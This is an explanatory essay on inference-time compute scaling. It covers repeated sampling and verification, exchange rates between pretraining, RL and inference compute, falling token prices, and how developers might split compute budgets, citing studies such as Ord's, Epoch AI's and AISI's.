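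AI agents combine these methods. Several agents can work on a problem at once, run experiments with software tools and message each other about what they find. The agents themselves make many of the decisions about when to revise, start again or stop.

The best way to use inference compute depends on how hard the problem is. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods with PaLM 2, an older Google model, on the MATH benchmark. On easy problems, repeatedly revising one answer worked best, probably because the first attempt was already close. On hard ones, a mix of revisions and fresh attempts did better. By matching the method to the difficulty, the team could get better results with 64 attempts than by picking the best of 256 independent ones. That comparison excludes the 2,048 attempts used to estimate each problem's difficulty.

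### Many attempts and the problem of choosing

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1% and N is 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, which take 300 times the compute of one, the chance rises to 95%.

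The gain disappears if no one can tell which attempt is right. A user who picks one of the 100 answers at random has a 1% chance of picking a correct one, the same as with a single attempt. Voting doesn't help either if some wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 5%, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting approaches a fixed limit as the number of attempts grows. Weighting the votes by a learned grader's scores raises the limit if the grader tends to score correct answers higher.

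In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 3 model from Meta attempt MATH problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000, which takes a hundred times the compute, raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a vote or a learned grader had to choose the final answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

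On programming tasks, tests can be used to pick a correct solution from several attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. With five attempts per task, the DeepSeek model solved more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price.

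Wrong solutions can still pass the tests. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, another 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and the user takes the first solution that passes. Then a third of the accepted solutions are wrong, however many attempts the model makes, so it cannot match a model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* when they ran accepted solutions to two sets of simple programming tasks through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the hidden tests more often, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute. With a penalty for each wrong solution accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard,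 and an accepted solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that such cases persisted as the number of attempts grew and were more common on harder problems. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof that passes a reliable checker is valid, so extra attempts can only improve the chance of finding a valid proof.

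### Equal gains for each multiplication of compute

Scores usually rise by equal steps each time inference compute is multiplied by the same factor. Ord observes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times the compute typically takes a reasoning model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark. That is about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling. The pattern held for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on versions of the AIME competition, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar pattern in cybersecurity tasks, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate.

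Repeated attempts at each problem can produce such a pattern. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will probably fail if it gets 10 attempts, but will probably succeed at least once in 300. If its success rate is 0.1%, it needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. If a benchmark's problems are spread evenly across these levels of difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve a similar number of new problems.

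In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord notes that o1's curve looks much like those from simple repetition. This resemblance makes published curves hard to interpret. Ord guesses that o1 does better than repetition, but the chart doesn't include the cost figures that would show this.

Cost rises much faster than the score. At $10 per million tokens, a 10,000-token answer costs 10 cents and an answer 100 times as long costs $10. The table is based on three assumptions: the shortest answer scores 20%, the model follows Ord's typical curve, and it writes 100 tokens per second.

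| Tokens per answer | Cost | Time to write | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.10 | under 2 minutes | 20% |
| 100,000 | $1 | 17 minutes | 50% |
| 1 million | $10 | 2.8 hours | 80% |

The first 30 points cost an extra 90 cents per question, or $3 for each additional correct answer. The next 30 cost another $9 per question, or $30 for each additional correct answer. That is cheap for a difficult engineering problem but far too expensive for a recipe. A company that answers a million questions a day would pay $100,000 a day for the short answers and $10 million for the long ones. Falling token prices reduce both bills, but the long answers still cost 100 times as much.

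OpenAI's o3 was an early example of extreme inference compute. On ARC-AGI, its most expensive setting used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1's cheapest setting. Ord puts the cost at about $3,000 per task, for puzzles that an untrained person would solve for $3 each.

For agents, multiplying total tokens by the output price greatly overstates the bill. Crosley calculates in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that 100 million tokens would cost $12,500 at the output price of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reported that a run of that size cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model, which has lower prices. Most of an agent's tokens are earlier text that the model reprocesses at each step, and developers charge far less for this repeated text than for new text.

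### Exchange rates between training and inference

Jones (2021) measured how far training compute and compute used during play can replace each other in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn, so Jones could vary training and search separately. A program trained with ten times the compute needed about one fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well, which means that using ten times the compute during play reduced the training compute needed to about one seventh.

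In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the question to language models in a report for Epoch AI. They compared five techniques, including search, repeated attempts and chains of thought. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. For tasks whose answers are easy to check reliably, they expected that a million times the inference compute could replace a thousand times the training compute. For other tasks, Epoch AI says the exchange often works over only a few orders of magnitude, beyond which extra compute of one kind replaces less and less of the other.

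From these two studies, Ord estimates that matching 100 times the training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Jones's rate gives only 15 × 15 = 225 times, so Ord's estimate is somewhat pessimistic, though it falls within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

These rates apply to a single answer. Snell and colleagues asked the question that matters for total compute: when does a small model that thinks longer beat a larger one, if both use the same compute for pretraining and all their answers together? A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both parts of the bill by M. For the same total, the developer could instead keep the small model and multiply its inference compute by:

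k = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

Here R is the number of tokens the model generates over its life divided by the number it saw in pretraining. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times as large at three levels of use:

| Tokens generated per pretraining token (R) | Extra inference the small model can afford (k) |
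|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

With light use, the small model could use so much more inference compute on each problem that it usually outperformed the larger model on easy and medium problems. With heavy use, it was better only on the easier problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute barely helped, and the larger model was better.

The comparison favored the small model. The large one got only one attempt per problem, and its extra pretraining compute went entirely into parameters, although adding data as well would have been more efficient. Snell and colleagues also had to fine-tune PaLM 2 to revise its answers, a skill that reasoning models now learn in RL. The numbers are therefore out of date, but the formula still applies. The more people use a model, the less thinking a developer can add to each answer before the total compute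 exceeds that of training and running a larger model.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used recent models to estimate the trade-off between training and inference compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly Jones's rate. The difference in inference FLOP is probably smaller, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

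The agreement with Jones may be a coincidence, because each figure comes from the average of the ten best scores in a group of models that differ in age and training method.

Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, but the larger model tended to gain more per token on harder benchmarks. The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training therefore varies by task. Longer thinking can replace training on problems that a smaller model can already handle, but on hard problems more training increases the gain from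 each token of thinking.

### Where longer thinking stops helping

Extra attempts help little if the model has almost no chance of success on each one. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has a 1% chance of solving the problem in 10,000. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, a family of small open models with little training on code, solved none of the CodeContests programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. But on the MATH benchmark, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Many of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since a short numerical answer is far easier to guess than a working program.

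Long chains of thought also give errors more chances to build up. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason why very long chains can lower accuracy. Another is that the model spreads its attention over more text. Longer chains can still help because reasoning models can catch some of their own errors.

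Ruiloba Portilla found that in most half-year periods since 2024, the models that used the most tokens did not score highest. This does not prove that using more tokens lowered scores, because the comparison is between different models and weaker ones may write more. The token budget at which scores peaked has also generally grown over time, so any limit on useful length is not fixed.

For agents, it is more informative to compare continuing a session with starting again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent systems 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes or speeding up code for AI chips. Each submission was scored, so the team could track progress throughout.

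The study used repeated independent attempts as its baseline. The best of ten attempts beats a single attempt 10 times out of 11, a 400-point Elo advantage. An agent that learns from its own work should therefore gain more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens. Several of the four agents did at first, but at the largest budgets all four gained less. They were still improving, but making new attempts and keeping the best would have improved their results more.

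On one packing task, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into different numbers of sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, a win rate of 82%, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The researchers suggest that an agent commits early to an approach and then has increasing difficulty abandoning it. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why a few moderately long sessions did best.

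In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, by contrast, the leading human contestants gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before. Liu and colleagues chose these contestants from the final rankings, which favours people who improved late. But in the one contest where they compared people and agents over the same hours, the top ten contestants overtook both agents, which had levelled off within three days.

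Waiting time is a more practical limit. At the speed assumed above, a chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours, while a hundred parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each take less than two minutes. Parallel attempts can therefore be worth using even when they use compute less efficiently. For agents, *Timely Machine* (2026) also counts the time that tools take to respond. If an agent spends most of a day waiting for experiments, generating text faster will hardly shorten the task.

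### Large budgets that paid off

Despite these limits, very large inference budgets produced important results in 2026, including an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. In *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, also calls the finding a weakness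 in the scheme.

Several agents worked on the problem. A researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly about organising the work. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. A single agent might have abandoned the idea, so parallel work seems to have prevented an early mistake from ending the search.

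HAWK is also a case where it is clearly better to spend on inference, because the attack had to be found only once. A $500 million frontier training run costs as much as 5,000 searches of this size, so enlarging pretraining to solve one such problem would make no sense.

Anthropic's second result was an attack on AES, a widely used cipher, weakened from 10 rounds of encryption to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Claude produced a billion output tokens to find it, the equivalent of 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. Compute alone was not enough. Early runs ended with the conclusion that the problem was too hard, and a researcher had to prompt Claude repeatedly to look for new ideas.

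Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because a program could carry it out from start to finish. As with repeated attempts, the benefit of using more compute depends on how easily someone can recognise a correct result.

AISI's tests suggest that large budgets help with more than a few famous problems. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder reports a gain of about 22% on the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

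In longer tests, AISI had models attack a simulated corporate network and an industrial control system. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The difference in tasks helps explain why Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus and AISI did not. A model has little left to do after answering an exam question, but it can use additional tokens to get further through a 32-step attack.

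Better models raised performance more than bigger budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate network attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. These figures don't separate the effects of pretraining and RL, but they suggest that a large inference budget helps a strong model much more than a weak one. Spending $100,000 on a language model a year before the HAWK attack would probably have achieved nothing, because Anthropic says that models at that time could not break even the most basic ciphers.

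## Whether the gains come from better training or from longer answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model's reasoning and also teaches it to make good use of a longer chain of thought. The developer pays for the training once but pays more for longer answers every time someone uses the model. If most of the benefit comes from better reasoning rather than longer answers, RL is a cheap substitute for a larger pretraining run.

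Longer answers can cost far more than the training that leads to them. Suppose a model costs $500 million to pretrain and another $500 million to run over its life. An RL stage that adds 1% to the pretraining cost takes $5 million. If the model then writes answers 30 times as long, its running costs rise to $15 billion. Each new customer adds to this cost, so having more customers doesn't spread it. Ord argues that the early reasoning models followed roughly this pattern, and that using more compute to improve models will increasingly mean raising the cost of each use.

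### Claude 3.7 Sonnet at equal length

To separate the two effects, Ord used Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, like Epoch AI, assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of answer length. Ord compared the older model's score with the score on this line at the same answer length. The gap between the two scores is what training added without longer answers, and the rest of the improvement came as answers grew longer.

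| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the 28-point gain from longer answers required answers up to 30 times as long, or roughly 6 points for each doubling of length. Training added 6 points, about as much as doubling the length of every answer would.

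Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributed only about half of the gain to longer thinking. It counted the whole improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as a gain from training. But Ord says the newer model's chain of thought is about twice as long as the older model's even in that mode, and counts the benefit of the extra tokens as a gain from length.

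Neither split shows what longer answers would have achieved without RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so most of the gain needed both RL and longer answers. Ord's figures do show how much of the gain requires extra compute every time the model is used.

### An exchange rate between RL and inference

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both used a logarithmic scale and covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points for inference compute and 16.5 for RL compute.

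Ord rounds this to half the slope. For the same gain, RL compute then has to grow by twice as many factors of ten:

growth in RL compute = (growth in inference compute)²

Letting a model think 100 times as long improves its performance as much as training it with 100², or 10,000, times the RL compute. By the same relationship, ten times the RL compute helps as much as thinking about three times as long.

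Other OpenAI charts show roughly the same pattern. On another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute that covered both o1 and o3. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord notes that this would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute, but the size of GPT-5's RL stage is not public, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

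Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. By the estimate given earlier, 100 times the pretraining compute, or one step in the GPT series, gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute. Squaring that 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for the same gain. With Jones's exchange rate from the board game Hex, the increase would be about 50,000-fold, so the estimate is sensitive to the exchange rate used.

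The first increases in RL compute were worthwhile because a tenfold increase added little to the training run, while the alternative was to triple the length of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the run 5.5 times as large. Increasing RL compute a millionfold from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. In November 2025, Ord therefore expected one or two more worthwhile jumps from increasing RL compute 10 or 100 times, with later gains coming mostly from longer answers.

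### How much the charts can support

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI recommends caution about the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's paper also reproduces a version of the charts on which OpenAI marked relative compute, and that version confirms the hundredfold range. The small number of points is still a problem, as is the reliance on one company's models and one kind of mathematics test.

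Rounding also affects the estimate noticeably. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the RL compute. But scores flatten as they approach 0% or 100%, and the inference chart covers more of these flat regions than the RL chart. Measuring progress in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) corrects for this and gives about 11,000 times. Ord's figure is therefore a fair reading of the charts, and the flattening doesn't account for the weak return on RL. Ord also tried S-shaped curves for Claude and still found a much smaller gain from training than from longer answers.

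Benchmarks with scores near the maximum are a bigger obstacle to repeating these comparisons with newer models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because the benchmark was saturated.

The slope of RL can also change. Epoch AI cites a study where a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI doubled its own slope, 100 times the RL compute would raise scores as much as thinking 100 times as long. The study used much less compute than o1 and o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has achieved such a gain. But OpenAI had little reason to save RL compute while RL was a small part of the total cost, and Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably steepened the slope since then.

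Some of the weak return may come from rollouts getting longer during training. As explained earlier, 100 times the compute may then produce only ten times as many updates. In that case, a score that rises with the logarithm of the number of updates will rise half as fast with compute as it would if rollouts stayed the same length. A developer could avoid this by limiting rollout length, but might lose some of the benefit of long reasoning.

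No such exchange rate can hold over the whole range. It would imply that a model with a ten-thousandth of the RL compute could catch up by thinking 100 times as long, yet models with little RL, such as the original GPT-4, soon stopped improving with more thinking. Epoch AI adds that RL has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. It agrees with Ord that RL achieves this largely by letting models work productively for longer, since harder tasks often take more steps.

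### Two replies about answer length

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected to Ord that RL makes models much better at the same answer length. The Claude comparison is evidence against this for the first round of reasoning training, when the gain at equal length was only 4 to 9 points. Ord's comparisons of later models support Hendrycks more. On a typical inference curve, matching a score with a third of the tokens is equivalent to scoring about 14 points higher at the same length. If both savings applied to the same tasks, GPT-5 would need about a ninth as many tokens as o1.

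According to *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026), a newer model may need fewer tokens because it reasons better at each step or just because it stops sooner. A curve of accuracy against answer length can't distinguish between these explanations. Both save money, but only better reasoning would mean that training had made each token more useful.

Josh You replied that the jump in answer length happened once, when reasoning models arrived, and that further gains would come from more RL. Token counts since then mostly support You on length:

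- To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December, according to Epoch AI.
- Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks.
- On the company's broader index, GPT-6 Astra wrote 42 million tokens, compared with a median of 62 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.
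- OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

It is less clear that RL caused these savings, because a better base model can also do more with each token. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning without writing down any steps, that RL does not seem to be driving this improvement, and that the improvement may require larger models. Pretraining could therefore explain some of the shorter answers.

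Answers also keep getting longer because people give agents longer tasks, and tests with fixed tasks don't measure this growth. In the AISI experiments described earlier, performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The cost of each use can then keep rising, as Ord predicted, but the customer also gets more work done. Epoch AI cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argues that even a high initial cost should be compared with the cost of having people do the task.

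Many ordinary users pay about $20 a month, and Ord thinks most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near term, roughly 15 times as much. A thousandfold increase in thinking would need much cheaper tokens or a specialised market, such as programming, where a better answer is worth far more.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

Tokens are getting cheaper, and models need fewer of them for a given result, so Epoch AI argues that the burden Ord describes is temporary. In its example, an AI first completes a complex programming task at a cost of $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

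In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured this decline from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices, so their figures include the cost of longer reasoning. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

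Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, later estimated a faster decline in price, 13-fold a year across benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

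Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early price decline comes from shrinking profit margins, and the compute needed for the task falls more slowly than its price. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking at openly available models, which face more competition because many companies can host them. After also adjusting for cheaper chips, they attributed about a threefold decline a year to better algorithms, the only part of the decline that lets a developer do more with the same chips.

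Benchmark prices may also be a poor guide to the cost of real work. Small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI says they seem more brittle elsewhere. In comments on Roodman and Bye's article, one reader noted that real work also involves retries, checks and human approval, whose cost probably falls more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline in prices reflects companies using investors' money to sell at a loss.

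### The cost of the newest models

The cost of getting the best performance can rise even while the cost of reaching any given score falls. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year in the period they studied, which is consistent with Ord's argument.

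But higher spending explained only part of the progress. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores improved 48% faster than scores at constant cost. The difference was only 14% on AIME and 12% on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from RL, which doesn't directly raise the cost of inference. That supports Hendrycks's side of the dispute, though the SWE-bench data are so sparse that the estimated price trend there could be zero.

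The 2026 data come mainly from Artificial Analysis, which runs each model on a fixed set of tasks and calculates an average cost per task. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis's September 2026 article on GPT-6.1 Sol and compares each score with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Cost per task | Score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 | — |
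| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | 6 points higher |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 1 point higher |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 5 points higher |

OpenAI's best result cost 64% more with GPT-6 Astra, even though the model used fewer tokens, because each token cost 2.5 times as much. A higher token price can reflect a larger model or a larger profit margin, so using fewer tokens doesn't prove that answers take less compute.

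Cheaper models quickly caught up with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of it in the same month, for less than a quarter of the cost. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched it at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Price cuts explain part of this. OpenAI halved the token price between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, which accounts for essentially the whole fall from $1.99 to $1.05 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol then cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though it wrote about 10% to 30% more output tokens, partly because of a larger discount on text the model had already processed. GPT-6 Astra was also expensive to begin with, so comparing later models with it overstates how fast the lowest available price fell.

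The newest model isn't always more expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and its price per token was 20% lower. If it also needed fewer tokens, as OpenAI reports for demanding tasks, the cost of OpenAI's best result fell. This goes against the prediction that each improvement must cost more per use, but a few months of one company's prices can't establish a trend.

The cost per task also depends heavily on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on an older version of Artificial Analysis's index and $3.26 on a later one, after the company had begun replacing easier tests with longer, more realistic work. Customers who keep asking for the same thing will pay less each year, but those who always give the best model the hardest task it can manage may pay more.

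The falling price of inference also makes longer thinking affordable. If inference for a given quality of work becomes ten times cheaper in a year, a customer can buy ten times as much for the same money, which is worth about 30 points in the middle of a typical inference curve. Longer thinking can then keep helping without raising the cost per use. But the pace of improvement would depend on how fast inference gets cheaper. The threefold annual gain from algorithms would support only about half as many points as a tenfold fall in price.

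## How a developer should divide compute between training and inference

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on training a model and how much on running it. In the simplest version of this problem, each tenfold increase in training compute T adds a fixed amount to performance, and each tenfold increase in the compute per answer I adds another fixed amount. For a developer who serves n answers from a total budget B:

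performance = a log T + b log I

B = T + nI

The weights a and b show how much each kind of compute helps. An extra FLOP of training adds a/T to performance, while an extra FLOP spread over all the answers adds b/(nI). If the two gains differ, the developer can improve performance by moving compute to the use with the larger gain. At the best split they are equal, which together with the budget gives:

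T = aB / (a + b)

nI = bB / (a + b)

With equal weights, training and inference each get half the compute budget. If the budget grows tenfold, both grow tenfold. The number of answers affects how much inference compute each one gets, but not the split.

Departing from this split wastes little compute for small improvements but a lot for large ones. Suppose the weights are equal and a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 1 for inference. Doubling both brings the total to 4 units. Quadrupling inference alone would bring the same improvement with a total of 5 units, or 25% more. But matching a tenfold increase in both through inference alone takes 101 units instead of 20, and matching a hundredfold increase takes about 10,000 instead of 200. Extra inference can therefore replace a doubling or so of training compute, but not growth of several orders of magnitude.

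The same reasoning extends to RL, and each of the three uses gets a share of compute in proportion to its weight. On Ord's estimates, 100 times the pretraining compute is worth 1,000 times the inference compute, and RL has half the slope of inference. The best shares would be 50% for pretraining, 17% for RL and 33% for inference. RL would make up a quarter of training compute, within the 20% to 28% range that Shen and colleagues calculated for chess models. The agreement may well be a coincidence, since Ord read the slopes from a few points on OpenAI's charts.

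### Erdil's case for roughly equal spending

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil also concluded that a company that minimises its costs should end up spending similar amounts on training and inference. Erdil assumed that multiplying training compute by ten can reduce the inference compute needed for the same performance to about a tenth. A company spending 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then spend 10 on each and offer the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. Any large imbalance leaves room for a similar saving.

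The best split between training and inference compute does not depend much on the exact exchange rate. If ten times the training compute replaced a hundred times the inference compute, the best share for training would be two thirds. A company that split 300 units evenly could then raise training by 26%, cut inference by 37% and get the same performance for 283 units. One use should get ten times as much compute as the other only if its weight is ten times as large. Jones's rate from the game Hex implies a training share of 54%, and Ord's rate implies 60%.

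Erdil also compared these predictions with early figures from OpenAI. By the rules of thumb given earlier, a model with N parameters and D training tokens takes 6ND of compute to train and 2N per token of inference, so inference compute equals training compute after 3D tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches that point after 30 trillion tokens of inference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, so a year's inference took about as much compute as one such training run.

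This comparison is weaker support than it seems, because final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If the cost of experiments rises in proportion to the cost of the final run, the rule should count both as training, and OpenAI's spending on inference that year was well below that total. Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly even split between inference and R&D in 2025 fits the argument better, though it doesn't show that OpenAI chose the split for this reason.

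The rule also implies that returns grow faster than the budget. With equal weights, doubling training compute halves the inference compute needed for an answer of a given quality. If the developer doubles inference compute as well, it can serve four times as many such answers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue similarly in *Train once, deploy many* that doubling compute more than doubles AI's output, because training makes every copy more efficient and the developer can also run more copies.

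### When the assumptions fail

The most serious problem with the argument for spending equally on training and inference is that neither kind of compute keeps helping at the same rate. Once longer thinking stops improving answers, any further budget should go to training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate, in figures reproduced by Epoch AI, that when answers take substantial resources to check, repeated attempts can replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and that this takes about 28 times the inference compute. Erdil thinks the argument is most likely to fail because developers run out of ways to substitute one kind of compute for the other. A company might use every known method of saving inference compute and still spend most of its compute on inference.

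Training can also reach a limit if the developer runs out of data. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a monopolist that chooses a model's size, its training data and how many tokens to sell. Customers pay more per token for a better model, but a larger model costs more to train and run. When data is plentiful, the most profitable model size and amount of data both grow roughly in line with the FLOP a dollar buys. When data is fixed, cheaper chips don't justify a larger model, so the most profitable training budget in dollars falls as chips improve.

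Hao and Merrill's model also drops the assumption that usage is independent of quality, so how much a company should spend on training depends on how quickly customers' willingness to pay rises with quality. They find that recent growth in training spending maximises profit only if data is not a constraint and willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. They measure quality by pretraining loss and leave out RL and longer thinking, so their result is only weak evidence on whether developers spend too much on training as a whole.

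Some answers are worth far more than others. Weighting performance on each question by its value doesn't change the best total amount of inference compute, but each question should get a share in proportion to its value. A question worth a thousand times as much as another should get a thousand times the compute, as long as more thinking still improves the answer.

When a FLOP of inference costs more than a FLOP of training, the rule gives shares of money instead of shares of FLOP. If the weights are equal and inference costs three times as much per FLOP, the developer still spends half its money on each but gets only a third as many FLOP of inference as of training. Falling chip prices partly offset this, because the developer pays for most inference after training has finished.

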